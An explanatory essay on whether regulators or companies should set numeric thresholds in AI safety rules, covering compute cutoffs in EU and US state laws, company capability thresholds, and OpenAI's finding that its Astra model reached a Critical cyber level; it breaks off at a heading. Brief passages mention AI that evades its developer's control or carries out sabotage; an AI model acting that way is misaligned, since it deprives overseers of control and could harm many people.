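# Who Should Set the Numeric Thresholds in AI Safety Rules: Regulators or Companies?

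## What is a numeric threshold in an AI safety rule?

A numeric threshold in an AI safety rule is a number above which the company that built an AI model must report something, run more tests, add protections or hold the model back. Speed and blood alcohol limits for drivers work the same way. Governments have written such thresholds into AI laws, mainly for frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. The companies that build those models have written other thresholds into their own policies. People disagree about whether governments or companies should choose the numbers, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how much the numbers differ.

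In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53, a law on catastrophic risks from AI. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Any developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases one. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing the risk. These duties depend on quantities the developer can count, not on what the model can do.

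The other case began at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety policy. A model is at that level if, for instance, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. This conclusion depended on test results and experts' interpretation of them, since the definition of "Critical" did not include the amount of computation used to develop the model.

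### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort thresholds by the quantity that each one limits.

A compute threshold is a cutoff in the total computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵, a tenth as many. A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can forecast its total before training starts. But it is a rough guide to danger, because a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one may have none.

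A capability threshold is a cutoff in what a model can do, such as OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets another in its safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model crosses that threshold if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Both definitions rely on words like "many" and "significantly" rather than figures, so somebody has to turn those words into a test score, or a judgement about several scores, before anyone can apply the thresholds.

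A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm. For example, American aviation regulators hold that a failure which would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. An AI rule might prohibit a model from raising the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths by more than a stated amount. California's statute defines a catastrophic risk partly by harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, but this is not a risk threshold because the statute requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", without giving a probability.

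Another type is the outcome threshold, described in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers. A company names the results it would find intolerable and the scenarios that lead to them, then tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

The more directly a threshold reflects harm, the harder it is to measure. People can count computation and test capability, but they can only estimate risk, and for AI they estimate it badly. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds to identify models that need closer scrutiny, capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, and risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

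### From a limit on harm to a test score

That last step, from a risk limit to a capability limit, takes some arithmetic. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start from a simple product for each way of doing harm:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

As a made-up example, suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of cyberattack 1,000 times a year. Each attempt has to pass three stages, with chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, so 1% of attempts succeed. Each success costs the victims $10 million, so the expected harm without AI is 1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $100 million a year.

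Suppose someone decides that no model may add more than $100 million a year to that total. A model that raised the criminals' chance of success at the last stage from 10% to 20% would double their overall success rate and bring the yearly harm to $200 million, which is exactly the limit. The risk limit therefore implies a capability limit, since the model must not raise the chance at the last stage above 20%. Testers can't watch real criminals use an unreleased model, so they might have the model attack a simulated company network instead. They then work out which score on the simulation corresponds to that much help, and the company checks the model against that score before release.

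The score limit that corresponds to a given risk limit depends on how a company releases its model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm that AI adds by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's servers. The factor is lower if only vetted customers get access, and it can be higher if anyone may download the model and remove its protections. If vetting halves the exposure, the model in the example adds $50 million of harm rather than $100 million, so the same risk limit allows a more capable model.

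Every step in this chain is an estimate, and some are weak. Anterola and colleagues say the inputs to their cyber model are illustrative. They measure cyber ability with a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which they call the best public proxy available but not a direct estimate of success in real crime. When they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to produce a number.

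Companies can also set capability thresholds without first stating how much risk they consider acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way still implies some level of acceptable risk, but because nobody has written that level down, people outside the company can't easily challenge it.

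### Whom a rule covers and what a company may release

Much of the argument about AI thresholds comes from confusing thresholds that determine which models and companies a rule covers with thresholds that set how safe they must be. California's 10²⁶ threshold determines only coverage. A developer may legally release a model trained with ten times that much computation, provided it publishes what the law requires. Coverage can also depend on revenue or spending. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses computation, revenue and spending as triggers for outside audits of AI companies, and gives the computation used in "pre-training", the first and usually largest phase of building a language model, as an example of a proxy that can go wrong.

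Any test for which companies a rule covers will be somewhat arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed Senate Bill 53, explains that most risks rise gradually, while a cutoff either covers a company or doesn't. In choosing a test, lawmakers have to weigh how well it tracks what they care about against how easily they can measure it.

A release limit works differently. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at its "High" level, one step below Critical, until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, regardless of release plans. The Astra finding therefore stopped work inside the company. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads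 were still on hold.

The objection that computation is a poor measure of danger is much stronger against a release limit than against a coverage test. Koessler and colleagues accept compute thresholds as a first filter but reject them as a basis for deciding whether a model may be released. A filter that lets in some harmless models wastes some effort, but missing dangerous ones is more serious, and better safeguards later in the process won't fix it.

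### Five decisions in every threshold

Setting a threshold involves five decisions: what to measure, what the number is, how to measure it, who judges whether a model has crossed it, and what happens then. The table shows who makes each decision in the two opening cases and in the scheme that Anterola and colleagues propose. Their scheme sets a floor, the loosest threshold the rule would accept, and any company may set a stricter one.

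| Decision | California's compute cutoff | OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold | Common floor, Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Legislature: training computation | Company: ability to find and exploit unknown flaws | Same for all companies: expected yearly harm, for cyber |
| The number | Legislature: 10²⁶ operations | Company: no figure, a description in words | Same for all companies, as a minimum |
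| How to measure it | Legislature lists what to include; developer counts | Company: its own tests and expert opinion | Same for all companies: a shared procedure |
| Who judges | Developer, in the first instance | Company | Independent auditors |
| What follows | Legislature: publication and reporting duties | Company: tighter security, paused work | An oversight body, if governments create one |

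The number may be the least important of the five. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company regards it as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, and AI's own contribution is a plausible main cause. If a normal year multiplies the effective computation behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The outcome depended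 less on the number than on whether a forecast could count as a measurement, which Anthropic had also decided when it wrote "expect" into the policy.

Whoever judges whether a model has crossed a threshold also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* reports that in 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the safeguards unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. OpenAI acted similarly when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A company that waited for proof of danger could use the same threshold and tests yet do nothing for months.

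Because the five decisions are separate, different parties can make them. In one California statute, the legislature chose the coverage test but delegated the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to large developers, who must set their own and describe how they define and assess them. Koessler and colleagues describe nearly the reverse, in which a company must stay under a fixed risk limit but may choose the safety measures it uses to do so.

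Outsiders can take over the judging while a company keeps the other tasks. Anthropic's policy leaves the final determination on risk to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside review in some cases, but it also recommends that third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), backs a version of this idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could check a company's measurements without choosing any of its thresholds.

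The company in all these arrangements is the developer, the firm that trains a model and releases it. Many people say "deployer" instead, but "developer" or "company" is clearer because "deployer" has several meanings. In the EU AI Act, as defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a hospital with a diagnostic tool, while the firm that built the tool is a "provider". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies the word to organisations that serve models or AI applications to end users. In California's statute, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to others, which a developer does on release day.

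### Three worries

The main argument against letting regulators choose the numbers is that developers know far more than any government office about what their models can do and how to test them. A regulator may therefore set a threshold at the wrong level or fail to update it as the technology changes.

Fixed numbers also encourage gaming, where a developer meets a threshold without providing the safety it was meant to secure. A developer might keep a training run just under a compute cutoff, or prepare a model to pass a test without reducing the danger the test is meant to measure.

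Letting companies set the thresholds raises the fear of a race to the bottom, in which each company loosens its safeguards because it expects to lose ground to competitors if it doesn't. This can happen even if no company wants weaker safeguards, as long as each believes a rival is about to adopt them.

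## Which thresholds have governments written into law?

The main number in almost every AI safety law is a compute threshold. The European Union uses two, 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOPs, while California and New York use 10²⁶. The US federal government also used 10²⁶ for a little over a year, until a new president revoked the order that set it. A company that trains a model above one of these thresholds has legal duties, mostly to test the model, report on it and publish documents about it.

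### The European Union's two lines

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those rules through its AI Office. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently, which leaves a small company unsure whether its model qualifies. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a numeric threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOPs to train and can generate language, or images or video from a text prompt.

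The Commission chose 10²³ FLOPs because training a model with a billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) takes roughly that much computation. An explanatory passage in the Act had already named a billion parameters as a sign that a model is general. To check the figure, the Commission estimated the computation used to train eight models of about that size and got totals from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs.

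The threshold is only an indication. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOPs to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold may be. The guidelines don't bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A company with a general-purpose model has four main duties, according to the official text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform firms that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Companies that publish a model's parameters under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties.

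Heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOPs. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model above this line has "high impact capabilities". That puts it in the class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which could do significant harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security. The company must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity. The exemption for freely licensed models does not apply to this class.

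The European Commission's *Article 52* requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations or learning that they will reach it. Companies allocate computation before a large training run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance and notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold.

The company can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The most natural argument is that the model falls short of the most advanced models, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed theirs. The Commission treats this as a standard that rises over time. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs might have been near the frontier when the Act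 became law and well behind it two years later, and its developer could use test scores to show this. The argument becomes harder to make the further a model is above the threshold.

A company can't avoid the classification by showing that its model has safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that the company has to keep managing, and the safeguards count towards that duty.

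The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOPs as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Only one of those criteria concerns computation, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it because of other properties, such as the type of data it takes in and produces. A company whose model the Commission designates can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

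Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model for testing or make a company withdraw it from the market. The AI Office treats these powers as a fallback for cases it can't settle by talking to the company, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

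### The American numbers

According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report to the federal government on the training, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a model like ESM3 would have exceeded it.

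The order also set a hardware threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it required reporting for computing clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough internal networks. At that speed, a cluster needs about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later. Developers above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each release and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow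 a plan for managing risk, called a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by one of these larger companies.

SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, with its figures of more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, counts serious injuries as well as deaths. It also requires the model to have played one of a few roles in the incident:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
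- It carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition determines which dangers a large developer's safety framework has to address.

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training frontier models. It defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act no longer prohibits release, and it uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It is stricter than California's law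 on incidents, which companies must report within 72 hours. It takes effect at the start of 2027.

Illinois has enacted a law of the same type. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey groups the three states together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

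### How a company counts its FLOPs

A company can estimate the computation behind a language model from two quantities: how many parameters the model has, and how many tokens it trained on. A token is a word or a piece of one. The Commission's guidelines give this approximation for large models of the standard design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

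The 6 comes from the two steps of training. The model first predicts the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

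6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

That is almost four times the EU's upper threshold and less than half of California's. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California does not class it as a frontier model, whatever Meta's revenue. Meta released the model before the EU rules applied, so the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A company can also calculate FLOPs from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. At the same rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10²⁵ in just over 23 days, and 100,000 would reach 10²⁶ in the same time.

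Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts any estimate that the company believes is accurate to within 30%. This margin makes no difference for Llama 3.1, but it matters for models near the 10²⁵ threshold. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs may have used as many as 1.17 × 10²⁵.

In both the EU and California, computation after the main training run also counts. This includes fine-tuning, in which a company trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. California's statute lists both. Under the EU's broader rule, a company should include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly updated its parameters, as reinforcement learning does.

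A company that generates its own private training data must also count the computing used to generate it, including for data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computing for all 100. It does not have to count safety testing or experiments that only informed its staff. It also does not have to count the training of a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning, or of a larger model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one.

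The formula for Llama 3.1 covers only the main run, so it gives a minimum. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that most published estimates have the same limitation, because researchers usually count only the final pre-training run. Developers planning a model near a legal threshold can't rely on those estimates. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU's Act with the revoked federal order and finds that neither attaches a duty to the computation a company uses to run a finished model for its users.

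In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the computation it took to train the original. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today and says the rule is mainly meant for the future. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for the same purpose.

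### Coverage in numbers, safety in words

Almost all of these figures determine whom or what a law covers, while the safety duties themselves are written in words. For models with systemic risk, the EU's AI Act requires companies to "assess and mitigate" risks and to have an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but it sets no test score or probability for either.

California's figures for harm don't set a safety limit either. Suppose a developer concludes that its model has a small chance of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people. The statute requires the developer to publish and follow a method for assessing and reducing that risk, but it doesn't specify how small the chance must be before the developer may release the model.

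New York's original bill came closest to setting a limit on danger. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill gave a number for the size of the harm but only the word "unreasonable" for its probability. Courts would have had to decide what that word meant, but amendments removed the ban before any case arose.

Raising or lowering a compute threshold therefore changes how many companies must assess their models, but not how much risk they may take. This weakens the worry that governments know too little to choose the numbers. A legislature that knows little about dangerous capabilities can still write a workable coverage test, because it only has to identify the companies that should check for those capabilities. It would need to know far more to write a release limit, and so far legislatures have mostly not tried.

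### Who can change a number, and how fast

Even a coverage test goes out of date, because companies use more computation every year and get more from each operation. Laws differ widely in how these tests can be updated.

| Number | Who can change it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²³ (guidance) | Commission alone | No set period |
| EU, 10²⁵ (statute) | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Three to six months after the Commission adopts the change |
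| US executive order, 10²⁶ (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce; the president could revoke the whole order | No set period |
| California, 10²⁶ and $500 million | Legislature and governor | Usually a legislative session, with effect from the next 1 January |
| New York, 10²⁶ and $500 million | Legislature and governor | Depends on the legislature's calendar |

The Commission raised the threshold in its guidance tenfold, from 10²² in the April 2025 consultation draft to 10²³ in the final July version, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. The draft had relied partly on models that universities and non-profit groups had built for research, which the Commission decided were not typical of what the Act should cover. The new figure was still in place a year later, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's bulletin *EU AI Act News* (2026).

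To change the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission has to adopt a "delegated act", which amends details of a law under powers granted by the legislators. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the steps. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period to six. If neither objects, the new number becomes law. It can take effect sooner if both say early that they won't object.

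Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks, so test scores could supplement the count of FLOPs. But the Commission decides when an update is necessary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that the Act has no formula for adjusting the number automatically. The Act also sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

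Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers. These recommendations are only advisory, so changing a definition requires a new bill.

The federal order was the easiest of these to adjust, because the Commerce Department could revise its technical conditions without a vote in Congress, but it was also the easiest to remove. A threshold that only a legislature can change will lag behind the technology, but companies can plan around it, and it is likely to outlast a change of government.

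### The dispute over the EU's 10²⁵

France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise its threshold before the rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply. Luca Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the two governments wanted to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research and a prominent voice on its risks, also favoured a revision, on technical grounds. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules.

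The following month the Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies on how the Act treats general-purpose models. Their subjects included the compute threshold, as MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reported, and possible supplements to it, such as safety benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches.

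In February 2026, the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission had moved the criteria for systemic risk, among other items, down the list. By April, it had still not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months.

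The EU then amended the AI Act without changing the threshold. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned some uses of AI to make sexual images. The amendments, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), skip Articles 51 to 55, which include every article on systemic risk. The threshold was still 10²⁵ when the Commission's power to issue fines began on 2 August. In September, *Beyond Training* listed that figure as in force, and no public report of a decision to change it had appeared by early December. If the Commission adopted a new figure in December 2026, it would normally become law in March 2027 at the earliest.

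*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. That would match California's threshold and release models the size of Llama 3.1 405B from the heavier duties, unless the Commission designated them individually. The right to contest a classification already offers some of the same relief, since a company can argue that an ageing model is no longer among the most advanced. But each company has to make that case separately and comply in the meantime, and the Commission has to answer each one. This takes little work for a handful of models but much more for the tens that Bertuzzi expected.

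Lack of information doesn't explain the Commission's delay well, because it had studies from its own researchers and requests from two of the largest member states. It also had the legal power to change the threshold without proposing a new law. It may have had reasons to wait, since companies want stable rules and raising the threshold would have removed models from scrutiny just as enforcement began. Changing the number takes three to six months, and by December 2026 the Commission had spent well over a year considering whether to start the procedure.

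## How do companies set thresholds of their own?

Legislatures have mostly left the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the companies, which had already started setting them. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, before the EU or any American state had a law on frontier models. The practice spread in May 2024, when 16 companies made joint safety commitments at an AI safety summit in Seoul. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them.

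According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable and the steps it would take to stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) later listed further companies that had signed.

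Each company decides for itself what is intolerable. It can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or expected use, as long as someone can assess whether the model has breached it. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help people build biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic still apply capability thresholds they wrote themselves.

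### Which dangers a company tracks

Before a company can set a threshold, it has to decide which dangers need one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to causing harm. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

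The criteria exclude some dangers that people worry about. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it did not meet the criteria, and handles political manipulation through its usage rules. It studies nuclear risks but sets no threshold for them, partly because nobody can fully test a model's knowledge of weapon design without classified information.

OpenAI also sets a high bar for "severe" harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people or $1 billion. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion in damage could therefore count as a catastrophe under the state's law but fall well short of OpenAI's bar. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many smaller harms.

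Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a different list of four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

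In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve published policies from companies as different as OpenAI, Amazon, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean search company Naver. Common elements include capability thresholds, protection of a model's parameters against theft, safeguards on release, conditions for stopping release or development, and rules on when to test. The policies are similar partly because companies borrow from each other. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its five criteria, and notes that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

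Readers can't judge how strict the policies are by counting shared elements. They have to read the thresholds themselves, because two companies can both have a threshold for cyberattacks even if one would stop a model this year and the other would not stop any model for years.

### Three approaches to cyberattacks

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model is at the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by running whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real attacks. A model reaches the Critical level, as Astra did, if it can find and exploit flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

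*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum critique, called the High level "pretty vague". It raised the concern that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything, so the danger would arrive before a model reached the threshold. It also said the Critical level sounded extremely high. OpenAI declared that a model had reached the Critical level less than a year and a half after publishing the definition.

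Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm a model adds. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a "severe" scale. To apply this threshold, the company needs to run a calculation like that of Anterola and colleagues with and without the model. The result also depends on conditions outside the model. If software makers began to repair flaws twice as fast, the same model might add much less harm.

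Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current when it updated the policy's web page on 2 December. According to a footnote in the policy, Anthropic handles the specific definitions in laws such as California's in separate compliance documents. Its document for California does cover cyberattacks.

The wording of a threshold can affect whether a model reaches it. Suppose a new model lets a moderately skilled criminal carry out ten times as many ransomware attacks, but the criminal still has to choose the targets and steer each attack. The model might not reach OpenAI's High level if OpenAI took that level to require automation. It would reach Google DeepMind's level if the added attacks caused enough harm. Anthropic's main policy wouldn't settle the matter.

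| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| What the cyber threshold describes | What the model can do with little or no human help | The expected harm that the model adds | No cyber threshold in this policy; a separate legal document covers the subject |
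| Figure in the threshold | None | None | None |
| What follows | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Security measures, and a review of safeguards before release | Restrictions that the company decides on model by model |

Anthropic restricts its models' hacking abilities. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cyber work, including some legitimate work. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. On 30 November 2026, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company was holding back its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the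 company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

A company can therefore act on a danger without having a threshold for it in its main policy, and it may act sooner because it doesn't have to wait for a model to meet a definition. But outsiders could not have used the Responsible Scaling Policy to predict Anthropic's delay, and they can't use it to check whether the company should end the delay in January.

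### From a sentence to a test to a safeguard

OpenAI's rating of Astra shows how a company applies its written standards. OpenAI starts with automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. It runs them at the model's highest settings and with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try to get the most out of the model. Even so, the company treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people may later find ways to get more from it.

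For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that a model may have reached a capability level. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the level. Otherwise the group can declare that the model has reached it, or ask for deeper evaluation, such as testing by human experts. The group also weighs other evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so scores alone do not settle the decision. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

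In a capture-the-flag exercise, where the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began to plan as though every new model could reach the High level. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High.

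OpenAI reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how much more a model can do, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the material during training. The company built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra ran code of its own choosing far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

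Experts then directed Astra to attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that let it run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account complete control of the machine. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level.

The definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while the examples OpenAI described came from a browser, a browser engine and an operating system. OpenAI cautiously judged that success on these few would carry over to many others, which triggered stricter safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid those safeguards could have looked at the same results and asked for more examples.

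### What the Critical rating led to

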